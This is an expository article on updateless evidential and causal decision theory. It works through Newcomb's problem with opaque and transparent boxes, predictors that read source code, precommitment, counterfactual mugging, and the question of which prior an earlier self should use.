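# Updateless evidential and causal decision theory: choosing as an earlier self would have precommitted

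## Predictors, precommitment and the two theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Two long-standing rival theories are evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the act that would cause the best result. Both evaluate acts from the agent's present situation, taking into account everything it has just seen. Updateless decision theories instead evaluate policies, which are rules that assign an act to each observation the agent might make, using the probabilities the agent held before the observation. The agent then follows the best policy, even if another act now looks better. EDT and CDT each have an updateless version, and the two versions sometimes recommend different policies.

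Most of the relevant cases involve a predictor, which many authors call Omega. Omega forecasts what an agent will choose and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. It usually makes the forecast by reading or running the agent's source code, the program that determines what the agent does in every situation. Humans don't literally have source code, but they may have dispositions stable enough for a good predictor to read.

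### Expected utility, evidential and causal

A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, take each way things might turn out, multiply its utility by its probability given the act, and add up the products. The philosopher Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the formula with a deliberate gap in it:

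EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

Here w ranges over the possibilities, u(w) is the utility of w, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for the agent's degree of belief in w on the supposition that it does a. There is more than one way to suppose that the agent does a, and EDT and CDT differ only in which one they use.

EDT puts an ordinary conditional probability there, the probability of w given that the agent does a. CDT instead uses the probability that w would have if the agent brought a about. Judea Pearl's work on causality provides one common way to make this precise. An intervention, written do(X), sets a variable from outside, so that its effects change but its causes stay as they were. For example, a drop in a barometer needle is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger is an intervention and doesn't change the weather.

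With the agent's observation written in, the two rules look like this, in a lightly simplified form of the notation that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*:

EDT: choose the act that maximises E[U | act, observation]

CDT: choose the act that maximises E[U | do(act), observation]

E[U | …] is the expected utility given whatever follows the bar. Both rules include the observation, so the agent updates its probabilities on what it sees before it compares acts. Theories that work this way are "updateful".

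Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* where the two theories' calculations differ. Suppose the world has a hidden state s, such as the contents of a closed box, which the act does not cause. EDT weights the outcomes by P(s | a), the probability of the hidden state given the act, while CDT uses the unconditional probability P(s). The theories can disagree only if the act carries information about s, because otherwise the two probabilities are equal.

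Such cases do not all favour the same theory. In one example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so EDT advises against it. CDT advises petting the kitten, since doing so does not cause infection. EDT looks superstitious here, but CDT looks bad in the next problem.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, but not what the prediction was. The forum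 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* calls the predictor Omega and gives it a record of 100 correct predictions out of 100.

| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Omega predicted one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Omega predicted two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates Nozick's point that two seemingly valid ways of reasoning about the problem, those of EDT and CDT, lead to opposite answers.

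Count each dollar as one unit of utility, and assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses. A follower of EDT conditions on the act, and the act is strong evidence about the prediction:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin.

A follower of CDT notes that the predictor has already acted. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Intervening on the act does not change p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, however accurate the predictor is.

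The predictor's accuracy does matter for EDT, but with these prizes, anything above 50.05% makes one-boxing the better act. Everitt and colleagues argue that the problem shouldn't be dismissed as a fantasy, because the predictor need only be slightly better than chance if the stakes are high enough. They mention employers who guess whether their staff are trustworthy and spouses who guess whether their partners are faithful. An artificial agent is even more exposed to prediction, since someone else may have a copy of its code.

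Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 survey that the same paper cites, 31.4% of 931 responses favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing. One-boxers point out that they tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, an argument known as "why ain'cha rich?". Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, which is not the fault of the person who reasons well. Meacham finds this reply consistent but weak, since it shows only that CDT approves of the acts it prescribes.

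Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) observe in *Functional Decision Theory* that a follower of CDT would eagerly sign a contract binding it to take one box if offered the contract before the prediction. Signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, which causes the million to be there. Yet when the Moment of choice comes, CDT advises taking both boxes, though the agent's desires have not changed and it has learned nothing surprising in between. Both camps can accept that CDT's advice changes in this way, and the updateless theories start from this fact.

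### Both boxes transparent

EDT avoids that conflict only as long as the agent can't see inside the second box. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made both boxes transparent to show that "why ain'cha rich?" can count against EDT too. In the version MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it there.

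Suppose the agent walks in and sees the million. A follower of EDT now assigns probability 1 to the million being in the box, so no act can give further evidence about the contents. This removes EDT's reason for one-boxing in the original problem. Taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000, so EDT now recommends taking both. CDT still recommends taking both, because it never counted the evidential link between the act and the contents. Most people will find this advice appealing, because they can see the extra thousand and taking it won't make the million disappear.

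Followers of either theory will rarely see the second box full. The predictor foresees that they would two-box and leaves the second box empty 99% of the time, so their expected winnings are $11,000. If they had bound themselves in advance to take only the second box whenever they saw it full, their expected winnings would have been $990,010. This assumes they would still take the $1,000 when the second box was empty. Before the prediction, an agent of either kind should be willing to pay up to the difference, $979,010, for a device that binds it in this way.

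CDT recommends precommitting only if the agent can do so before the prediction. Meacham describes a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. No commitment the agent makes can causally influence that prediction, so CDT gives the agent no reason to make one. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes the general point that CDT's verdict on a policy can depend on the moment from which the policy is evaluated. An agent who follows EDT would bind itself even after the prediction, provided it had not yet looked into the boxes.

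### Binding as an extra act and binding as willpower

A precommitment, or binding, is an earlier step that irrevocably fixes a later act. Meacham distinguishes two senses of the word.

An agent may be able to bind itself because it has extra acts available. At noon it can sign a contract with a ruinous penalty or, if it is a program, rewrite its own code. Meacham models this by adding branches to the agent's decision tree. Each point of choice gains one binding act for every complete strategy, and each such act takes the agent directly to the outcome that the strategy would have led to. He also allows partial bindings, which settle what the agent does in a particular situation and leave everything else open. The transparent-box problem requires only a partial binding: "if I see the million, I take only that box".

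Binding can also mean willpower, which seems the more natural reading. The agent then has the same available acts as anyone else but always carries out its plans. This doesn't help a follower of EDT or CDT. If the agent plans to do what its theory will recommend at each point, it acts as it would have anyway. If it instead plans to one-box on seeing the million and sticks to the plan, it leaves the thousand behind, which its theory forbids, so it isn't a follower of that theory.

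The claim that EDT and CDT agents "would precommit" is therefore about extra acts, such as signing the contract at noon. On both theories, signing has the highest expected utility at that time. Once the agent has signed, it has no decision left to make when it sees the million. An agent that was never offered a contract doesn't get this benefit, however strong its character, and will take both boxes if it ever sees the million.

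### Acting as if bound

Updateless decision theory closes that gap by changing the theory rather than the agent's options. An agent that follows it does what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to, even though it never did. When it sees the million, it leaves the thousand, because an earlier self choosing before the prediction would have wanted it to. That earlier self may be imaginary. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such an agent gets the same results as one that actually bound itself. The predictor fills the box according to what it expects the agent to do, so a reliable disposition to leave the thousand has the same effect as a binding commitment.

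The idea predates the name "updateless decision theory". David Gauthier, a moral philosopher, came to it partly through the problem of deterrence, where intending to retaliate may be beneficial even though retaliating never would be. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reports Gauthier's view that it is rational to form an intention when forming it maximises expected utility, even if performing the intended act would not. Gauthier turned to predictors in a 1989 paper, "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor", which MacDermott and colleagues cite for a version of the transparent-box problem. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, built on that work, and Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit him with advocating choice among global policies instead of single acts. His view met opposition early on, including from Derek Parfit, whose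 objections are set out in the blog post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. They start from the observation that being irrational can sometimes be beneficial.

The version later labelled "Updateless Decision Theory", which gave the family its name, came from outside academic philosophy. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string X that records all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output. Dai proposes comparing what would follow, in every program that the AI cares about and that runs S, if S returned one output rather than another when given X. In one example, a routine called Omega_Predict takes S as its input, so the choice of output bears on the prediction as well as on the act. The algorithm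 never sets aside the worlds in which it would have seen something else.

In this first form, Dai's algorithm picked an output for the one input it had received. In a 2010 follow-up, it chose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. A comment under the original post had already put the basic idea more plainly, saying that the agent should do what its creator would want it to do. The creator, who corresponds to the earlier self, is imagined to have had unlimited time to write a table with the best output for every possible input. The agent then looks up the entry for the input it receives.

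Meacham's paper also came out in 2010. In the course of an argument about whether agents who cannot bind themselves may blame their losses on that inability, he proposes "cohesive decision theory", which ranks complete strategies by the beliefs and values the agent started with:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

CS is the proposition that the agent acts on a particular comprehensive strategy, ic stands for the agent's initial degrees of belief, and iu stands for its initial utilities. The colon is the same placeholder as before, so the theory has an evidential and a causal version. Meacham stresses that following the theory requires no willpower and no earlier act of commitment. Like standard decision theory, it specifies what an agent should do in a given situation. He lists the evidential version's advice to one-box with transparent boxes among its counterintuitive consequences, though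 others see that advice as the theory's main success.

The version of the transparent-box problem used here, in which Omega reads the agent's source code, comes from Stephen Casper's *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a survey of decision-theoretic weaknesses that advanced AI systems might have. Casper holds that every updateful theory has an updateless counterpart, which recommends the choices that one's past self would agree to commit to. In this problem, the past self must commit before Omega reads the code, and Casper concludes that Updateless-EDT and Updateless-CDT both one-box. He adds that the past self should have all the information the agent has now. Read strictly, that would include having seen the million, and an earlier self that already knew the box was full would have little reason to commit to anything. The rule must therefore separately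 specify what the earlier self knows.

MacDermott and colleagues supply the short names, UEDT and UCDT, and formulas to go with them:

UEDT: choose the policy that maximises E[U | policy]

UCDT: choose the policy that maximises E[U | do(policy)]

The updateless rule replaces the act in the EDT and CDT rules with a policy and removes the observation. Both changes are necessary. An agent that compared policies but still conditioned on seeing the million would treat the million as safe and prefer a policy of taking both boxes. The agent still uses the observation when it acts, because a policy can prescribe one act for a full box and another for an empty one, and the agent has to look to know which applies.

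UCDT also differs from CDT in the original problem, where the second box is opaque. CDT two-boxes there, but UCDT one-boxes, because adopting a policy of one-boxing before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box.

To find out what the two theories recommend in a new case, one can proceed as follows:

1. Describe the problem: what Omega reads, what it predicts, what it does with the prediction, and which policies are open to the agent.
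2. Fix what the earlier self knows, and with it the prior, meaning the probabilities the agent held before the observation.
3. Work out E[U | policy] for each policy and pick the highest. This is the advice of UEDT.
4. Settle whether the intervention comes before or after Omega reads the code, then work out E[U | do(policy)] for each policy and pick the highest. This is the advice of UCDT.
5. Compare the two answers and, if they differ, find the correlation that one calculation counts and the other cuts.
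6. Decide whether to follow the advice, given that the agent never in fact committed itself to anything.

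## What Omega reads and which policies are available

We can compare policies only if the problem description gives every policy a definite result, or at least definite probabilities over results. Such a description is easy to get wrong when both boxes are transparent, because the agent sees what Omega predicted and can do the opposite.

### What source code tells Omega

Suppose the agent is a deterministic program, one that always returns the same output for the same input. Anyone with a copy of the source code can then find out how the agent would respond to a situation, even one that will never come about, without looking into the future. Omega can run the program on a description of a full box and then on a description of an empty one. It can also reason about the code without running it, much as a programmer can see from a few lines that a function will never return a negative number.

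Omega's model of the agent need not be an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. They compare the agent and predictor to two distant calculators that are both adding 6288 and 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too. An occasional fault in either calculator weakens this connection but doesn't remove it, and an Omega that is right 99% of the time is like a slightly faulty calculator.

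People are harder to read than programs. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that predicting a human choice almost perfectly would require simulating the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any. A predictor just accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree could instead use statistical patterns in traits such as a participant's age or course grades. Such a predictor reads only traits that tend to go with the participant's policy, and changing the policy would not change those traits. If Omega reads source code, however, a program with different responses would have given it different code to read.

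Source code also contains more than a policy, since two programs can work differently and still return the same output for every input. A comparison of policies can determine how agents fare only if Omega ignores such differences. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards agents that follow the rule of picking the alphabetically first act and punishes all others. Two agents with the same policy could then fare differently because they arrived at it by different rules. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, responds only to what she expects the agent to do.

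### The four policies

With k available acts and n possible observations, there are kⁿ deterministic policies. In the original Newcomb problem, the agent sees the same closed box whatever Omega predicted, so there is one possible observation and two policies. With transparent boxes, the agent may see a full second box or an empty one, which gives 2² = 4 policies.

| Policy | On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box |
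|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| One-box only if full | Takes one box | Takes both |
| One-box only if empty | Takes both | Takes one box |
| Always two-box | Takes both | Takes both |

A program could implement any of the four policies, including "one-box only if empty", which looks perverse because an agent that takes only an empty box leaves with nothing. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) assumes that an agent facing an empty second box will take the $1,000, which leaves only the response to a full box to compare. But the perverse policy is worth keeping because it is a useful test of the problem's description.

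Each of these four policies is part of what Meacham's theory calls a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could ever face. The table lists only the part that concerns the boxes. Holding the rest fixed is harmless as long as nothing else depends on what the agent does here. Similarly, Neal explicitly requires that participants in the standard problem care only about the money from this one episode and have no reason to build a reputation for the next.

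The table also leaves out agents that choose at random. MacDermott and colleagues handle these by letting the agent observe a source of randomness before it acts. If the agent sees a coin flip as well as the second box, it has four possible observations and 2⁴ = 16 policies. The description must then specify whether Omega can foresee how the coin lands. If it can't, and the agent one-boxes on heads and two-boxes on tails, Omega's predictions will be no more than 50% accurate, even if it reads the agent's code perfectly.

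### Predictions that the agent can falsify

In a natural version of the transparent-box problem, Omega puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box. Some published versions, including Gauthier's from 1989, use this rule.

Suppose the agent's policy is "one-box only if empty". If Omega predicts one-boxing, it fills the box, and the agent sees the million and takes both boxes. If Omega predicts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only that box. Either prediction is therefore wrong, even if Omega knows exactly what the agent would do in each case.

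Lowering Omega's accuracy from 100% to 99% doesn't help. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, this policy is inconsistent even with the purely statistical claim that the second box is empty in 99% of the cases where the agent two-boxes. An agent with this policy takes both boxes only when the second one is full, so it is empty in none of those cases.

By contrast, either prediction would come true under the policy "one-box only if full." If Omega predicts one-boxing, the agent sees the million and one-boxes. If it predicts two-boxing, the agent sees an empty box and two-boxes. The problem description therefore doesn't determine whether the agent gets a million or a thousand.

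Meacham, retelling Gibbard and Harper's case, adds rules to handle both policies. Agents may take boxes only if their dispositions allow a correct prediction, so an agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty may not take any. For an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full, Meacham suggests assuming that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty.

The other repair has Omega predict only the response to a full box, as in the version that MacDermott and colleagues use. They cite Yudkowsky and Soares and Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* as precedents. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty now gets an empty box, takes it and leaves with nothing. This doesn't falsify Omega's prediction, which was only about what the agent would do with a full box.

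If Omega makes no errors, the three descriptions lead to these payoffs:

| Policy | Omega predicts the act | Meacham's version | Omega predicts the response to a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if empty | No correct prediction | May not take any box | $0 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

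Under Meacham's repair, the agent gets the million only if it would also leave the $1,000 behind when the second box is empty. Under the other repair, it can take the $1,000 from beside an empty box without reducing its chances of the million. Both repairs are coherent, since one can treat exclusion as another outcome, but Meacham's needs a special rule for each awkward policy. From here on, Omega predicts only the response to a full box.

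This choice complicates the meaning of "99% accurate". If Omega leaves the box empty because it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it full, the agent never sees a full box, and its behaviour never puts the prediction to the test. Someone would have to run the agent's code on the missing input to check. Neal's conditions for the standard problem can't simply be carried over either. One of them is that nothing a participant knows should change the probability that the prediction is correct, given the act chosen. An agent that sees the million and takes both boxes knows for certain that Omega got it wrong. With transparent boxes, the accuracy therefore has to be stated for each policy, as it stands before the agent looks:

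P(box full | policy one-boxes on a full box) = 0.99

P(box full | policy two-boxes on a full box) = 0.01

### Drawing the problem as a graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised* causal graphs, which give each ordinary node a companion node, its mechanism. The mechanism determines how the ordinary node responds to the variables that feed into it. The mechanism for the agent's act is the agent's policy.

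Four nodes are enough to follow the transparent-box problem: the policy, the prediction, the act and the payoff. The contents of the box follow directly from the prediction, so they don't need a node of their own. The arrows are:

- policy → prediction, because Omega reads the code (in the full graph this arrow passes through a node for Omega's method of predicting);
- policy → act, because the agent carries out its policy;
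- prediction → act, because the agent sees whether the box is full;
- prediction → payoff and act → payoff, because the money depends on what is in the boxes and which of them the agent takes.

The graph for the original problem is the same but lacks the arrow from prediction to act. In both graphs, the policy node replaces the vaguer "predisposition" that other diagrams use to explain why act and prediction are correlated.

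The arrows also give an order for calculating probabilities:

P(policy, prediction, act) = P(policy) × P(prediction | policy) × P(act | policy, prediction)

If an agent's policy is "one-box only if full", Omega fills the box with probability 0.99. If the box is full, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If it is empty, the agent takes both and gets $1,000. The same steps work for the other three policies and any level of accuracy, and never produce a contradiction.

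If the prediction depends on the act itself, as in the description that failed, an arrow runs from act to prediction. Another runs from prediction to act, because the agent looks before it acts. The two arrows form a cycle, so the probabilities of the predictions and the acts depend on each other and neither can be calculated first. No assignment of probabilities fits both arrows for the policy "one-box only if empty", while many fit for "one-box only if full".

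MacDermott and colleagues argue that the contradiction remains even if the arrow from act to prediction represents only a correlation, so it can't be blamed on backward causation. In the original problem, that arrow is harmless because the agent can't see the prediction, so no arrow runs from the prediction back to the act. Their general rule is that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's policy and never on its act. A prediction about how the agent would respond to one particular observation follows this rule, because that response is part of the policy.

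*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* argues that decision theorists tend to treat causal diagrams as heuristic devices, without the formal content needed to derive results. Here the arrow from policy to prediction shows only that the prediction depends on the policy. Calculating anything also requires the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01.

### The agent as a program that receives an input

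Dai describes the same dependence without a graph. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the world is itself a program, which calls the agent's program S as a subroutine. Dai's worked example is a different problem, but one can write the transparent boxes in the same style:

```
if Omega_Predict(S, "full") == "one-box":
    box = 1000000
    act = S("full")
else:
    box = 0
    act = S("empty")

payoff = box
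if act == "two-box":
    payoff = payoff + 1000
```

The function Omega_Predict takes a program and an input to run it on. In the version used here, that input is always "full". If Omega instead had to predict the agent's actual act, the input would have to be what the agent will see. That depends on what Omega_Predict returns, so the function would require its own result before it could start, which is another form of the same cycle.

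When S receives the input "full", the agent may be standing in front of a million dollars, or Omega may be running S to see what it would do. S gives the same output in both cases, so the agent has to consider both. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar remark about a blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where the agent acts as if it couldn't tell a real threat from the blackmailer's forecast of its response. Omega doesn't have to run S itself, since Dai extends the idea to any program that is logically equivalent to S, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. This framework doesn't stipulate Omega's accuracy, so the agent has to examine Omega_Predict and judge how closely its result follows the output of S.

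LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a simple case in which Dai's first version goes wrong because it picks only one output at a time. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and asks whether it wants $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ.

Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent thinks that on tails it would have asked for $10 with probability q, whatever it says now. Asking for $10 is then worth 10q, and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − q). If q is above 2/3, the agent asks for $10, and by the same reasoning it would do so on tails. Its expectation is correct and it gets $10, although it could have had $20. An agent that compares whole input-output maps doesn't have this problem. Of the four possible maps, always asking for $20 pays $20, always asking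 for $10 pays $10, and the two mixed maps pay nothing.

Whether this matters with transparent boxes depends on the version. If Omega predicts only the response to a full box, the agent can choose its two responses separately, because taking the $1,000 from beside an empty box is better whatever it would do with a full one. In Meacham's version, one-boxing on a full box earns the million only if the agent would also one-box on an empty one, so an agent that considers only the input "full" can't work out what its answer is worth.

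Soares and Fallenstein call the choice of a whole map from observations to acts "policy selection". They argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing this way, because if the best plan is to do whatever looks best after each observation, that plan is one of the policies it can select. An agent that decides only after each observation can't always follow the policy that a policy-selecting agent would choose. Soares and Fallenstein judge policies by their prospects before the observation, a standard that an opponent of updateless theories would question. They also assume that someone has already specified which acts are available and what the agent can observe.

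### What the description must state

The table below lists what must be settled before evaluating a policy, along with the answers used from here on for the transparent-box problem. The time when Omega reads the code has its own row because an agent may be able to change its policy, and a change made after that time cannot cause a different prediction.

| What to state | Transparent boxes, as used here |
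|---|---|
| What the agent may observe | A full second box or an empty one |
| Which acts and policies are available | Taking one box or both, so four deterministic policies |
| What Omega reads | The agent's source code |
| When Omega reads it | Once, after the point at which the earlier self would have committed and before Omega fills the box |
| What Omega predicts | What the agent would do on seeing the million |
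| What Omega does with the prediction | Puts in the million if it predicts one-boxing and leaves the box empty otherwise |
| How accurate Omega is | 99% for every policy, before the agent looks |
| What the agent knows about the set-up | All of the above |
| What the agent values | The money from this one encounter, with each dollar counting equally |

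## What the earlier self is assumed to know

Casper's rule gives the past self all the information the agent has now, which defeats the purpose if taken literally. Counterfactual mugging, a problem from Casper's survey, helps show what the past self should know instead.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, which is honest and can read the agent's source code, announces that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10, but only if the code showed that the agent would hand over $1 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $1. It won't punish a refusal, and the agent will never meet it again. The amounts here are Casper's; Nesov used $10,000 and $100.

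Nesov rules out two easy justifications for paying. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand. He also stipulates that, if there are many quantum worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so the agent can't be paying for the sake of counterparts in other worlds who win the prize.

The agent has a choice to make only on tails, which leaves two policies. Assume that Omega reads the code without error:

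Pay: 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50

Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

An earlier self that doesn't know how the coin will land therefore commits to paying. The evidential and causal versions both give these figures, as long as the commitment comes before Omega reads the code.

If the earlier self also knows that the coin will land tails, the probability of heads drops to zero, so paying is worth −$1 and refusing is still worth $0. An earlier self with all of the agent's information therefore refuses, as followers of ordinary EDT and CDT do. Casper can't have meant this, because he judges decision theories by what a utility maximiser would want to precommit to and lists refusing among the failures of CDT. Comparing whole policies doesn't help an agent that still conditions on tails, which is why MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

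*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game with cards. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she can show or hide it. She would like to show a low card, but if she always does, hiding a card reveals that it is high. An earlier self that already knew the card was low would see no reason to hide it.

### Structure, probabilities and observation

Casper's phrase makes sense if we divide what the agent knows into three parts and assume the earlier self knows only two of them, the structure of the problem and the probabilities.

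| | Counterfactual mugging | Transparent boxes | Does the earlier self know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Omega's rule for paying, the amounts, what Omega reads and when | Omega's rule for filling the box, the amounts, what Omega reads and when | Yes |
| Probabilities | Heads and tails are equally likely | The box is full with probability 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the policy | Yes |
| Observation | The coin landed tails | The second box is full | No |

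In Nesov's story, Omega explains its rule and the result of the toss at the same time, so the agent never knew the rule before learning the result. This doesn't matter, because the earlier self can be imaginary.

With transparent boxes, the policy and Omega's accuracy together determine how likely the box is to be full, so no further probability is needed. The coin is different. Its chance of landing heads doesn't depend on the policy, so the prior has to come from somewhere else. Let h be the prior probability of heads. Paying is then worth

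10h − 1(1 − h) = 11h − 1

which is positive whenever h is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. If Omega reads the code with 99% accuracy, the threshold rises slightly, to about 9.3%. With Nesov's amounts and a perfect Omega it is 1/101. People can therefore disagree a good deal about the coin and still agree that the agent should pay, but an earlier self that was 95% sure of tails would refuse to pay the $1.

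Discussions of the problem usually state that the coin landed tails and then evaluate policies with a prior of 50%. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* points out that this involves inferring a suitable prior from the story, and that including the prior in the problem statement avoids the ambiguity.

It isn't always clear what belongs to the structure, since the agent also observes Omega's arrival. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces No-mega, an equally trustworthy being that rewards agents who would *not* have paid Omega. Let q be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, and let No-mega's reward be $10. A later comment calculates that paying Omega is worth 4.5(1 − q) and refusing is worth 10q. Paying is better only if q is below 9/29, or about 31%.

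That commenter had earlier objected that neither choice of prior looks right. If the agent goes back to before it knew which being it would meet, its prior seems needlessly old. If it keeps everything it has learned, it still knows that the coin landed tails, and it refuses to pay. The objection has some force, but the two facts differ. Forgetting that the coin landed tails brings back a possibility in which the agent's policy earns it $10. Forgetting that Omega arrived brings back possibilities that change the ranking of policies only if something in them rewards or punishes the agent for how it would treat Omega. Another comment argues that such possibilities roughly cancel out, because a being that rewards paying Omega is about as likely as one that rewards refusing. If so, we can safely treat Omega's arrival as part of the structure. If they don't cancel, the description omits something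 relevant that the earlier self should know.

### How the policy responds to evidence

An updateless agent still uses its observation when it acts, as it does with transparent boxes. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, lets the agent see it and offers $10 for naming the side that is up. Under the prior, always saying "heads" is worth $5, and naming whichever side is up is worth $10. The calculation gives heads and tails equal weight, but under the policy it selects, the agent's answer depends on what it sees. Meacham makes the same point about his cohesive decision theory, in which the agent's current degrees of belief are part of the input to a comprehensive strategy.

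We can see when updating on the observation leads to the same acts by writing a policy's value as a sum over observations o:

E[U | policy] = Σ P(o | policy) · E[U | o, policy]

In the causal version, do(policy) replaces policy throughout. Suppose the act prescribed for one observation affects neither the probability of any observation nor the payoff after any other observation. The agent can then maximise each term separately, which is what it does when it updates and picks the best act. Most everyday decisions meet this condition, so *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* says that conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy.

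In counterfactual mugging, the payoff on heads depends on what the policy prescribes on tails. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the probability of seeing a full box depends on what the policy prescribes on seeing one. In both cases, an agent that chooses each act to maximise only that observation's contribution to expected utility can miss the best policy.

### Whose prior

Almost everyone gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, so the question of whose probabilities to use is easy to miss in the original problem. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) replaces the coin with an urn containing one marble, either red or blue. If the marble is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units of utility, provided the agent would have given up 1,000 units had the marble been blue. The possible gain and loss are equal, so committing to accept the loss is worthwhile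 only if the prior probability of red is above 50%.

The agent has spent a long time investigating the marble, and its estimate of the probability that the marble is red has gone up and down. Unknown to the agent, other people have been running a prediction market on the same question. Omega now reveals that the marble is blue and asks for payment. If the agent's estimate was, say, 60% last year and 40% last month, last year's self would have committed to paying and last month's would not. The post leaves open which information should go into the calculation. One commenter compares this to hindsight bias in legal practice, where a court may have to judge how likely an accident looked before it happened.

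Meacham's formula for ranking comprehensive strategies raises the same question, because it uses the agent's initial degrees of belief, ic, and initial utilities, iu. Meacham considers three ways to understand ic.

The earlier self could be assumed to have the agent's first credences, its degrees of belief at the very start. Meacham finds this uncomfortable because there seems to be no good reason to single out the agent's first credences over its last. An agent that started out 95% sure that coins land tails would always refuse Omega, however much it later learned about coins.

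He prefers to use the agent's "ur-priors", the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think everyone should have the same ur-priors. Subjective Bayesians allow them to differ, so two agents with the same evidence could disagree about whether to pay without either being at fault. An agent with no evidence also hasn't learned that Omega will turn up rather than No-mega, so on this reading the calculation has to include No-mega.

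The last candidate, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. These don't depend on accidents of the agent's own history, but we then have to say what makes a subject ideal.

For the coin, it may not matter which candidate we choose. In a footnote, Meacham imagines a Newcomb problem in which the agent's initial credences already encode the contents of the boxes. The agent has always expected one-boxers to leave with nothing, so even a follower of EDT who could bind herself would take both boxes. But if she also knows that the predictor has a 99.9% chance of being right, her credences violate something like the Principal Principle, which requires degrees of belief to match known chances. By the same principle, an earlier self that knows the coin is fair but doesn't know how it landed should assign 50% to heads. The marble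 has no known chance, so the candidates can still differ on it.

### Estimated credences and current utilities

Agents may not remember or know what their initial credences were. Meacham has a second formula that uses the agent's present estimate of them:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

Each icᵢ is a set of credences the agent might have started with, and cr(icᵢ) is the agent's current credence that it did start with that set. The inner sum evaluates the strategy by one such set, and the outer sum averages the results. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its initial credence in heads was 50% and that it was 2%. The average is 26%, so paying Omega is worth 11 × 0.26 − 1 = $1.86. An agent that knew it had started at 2% would value paying at −$0.78 and refuse.

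The current credences in this formula are about what the agent used to believe, so being certain that the coin landed tails does not lower the value of paying unless the result is evidence about those past beliefs.

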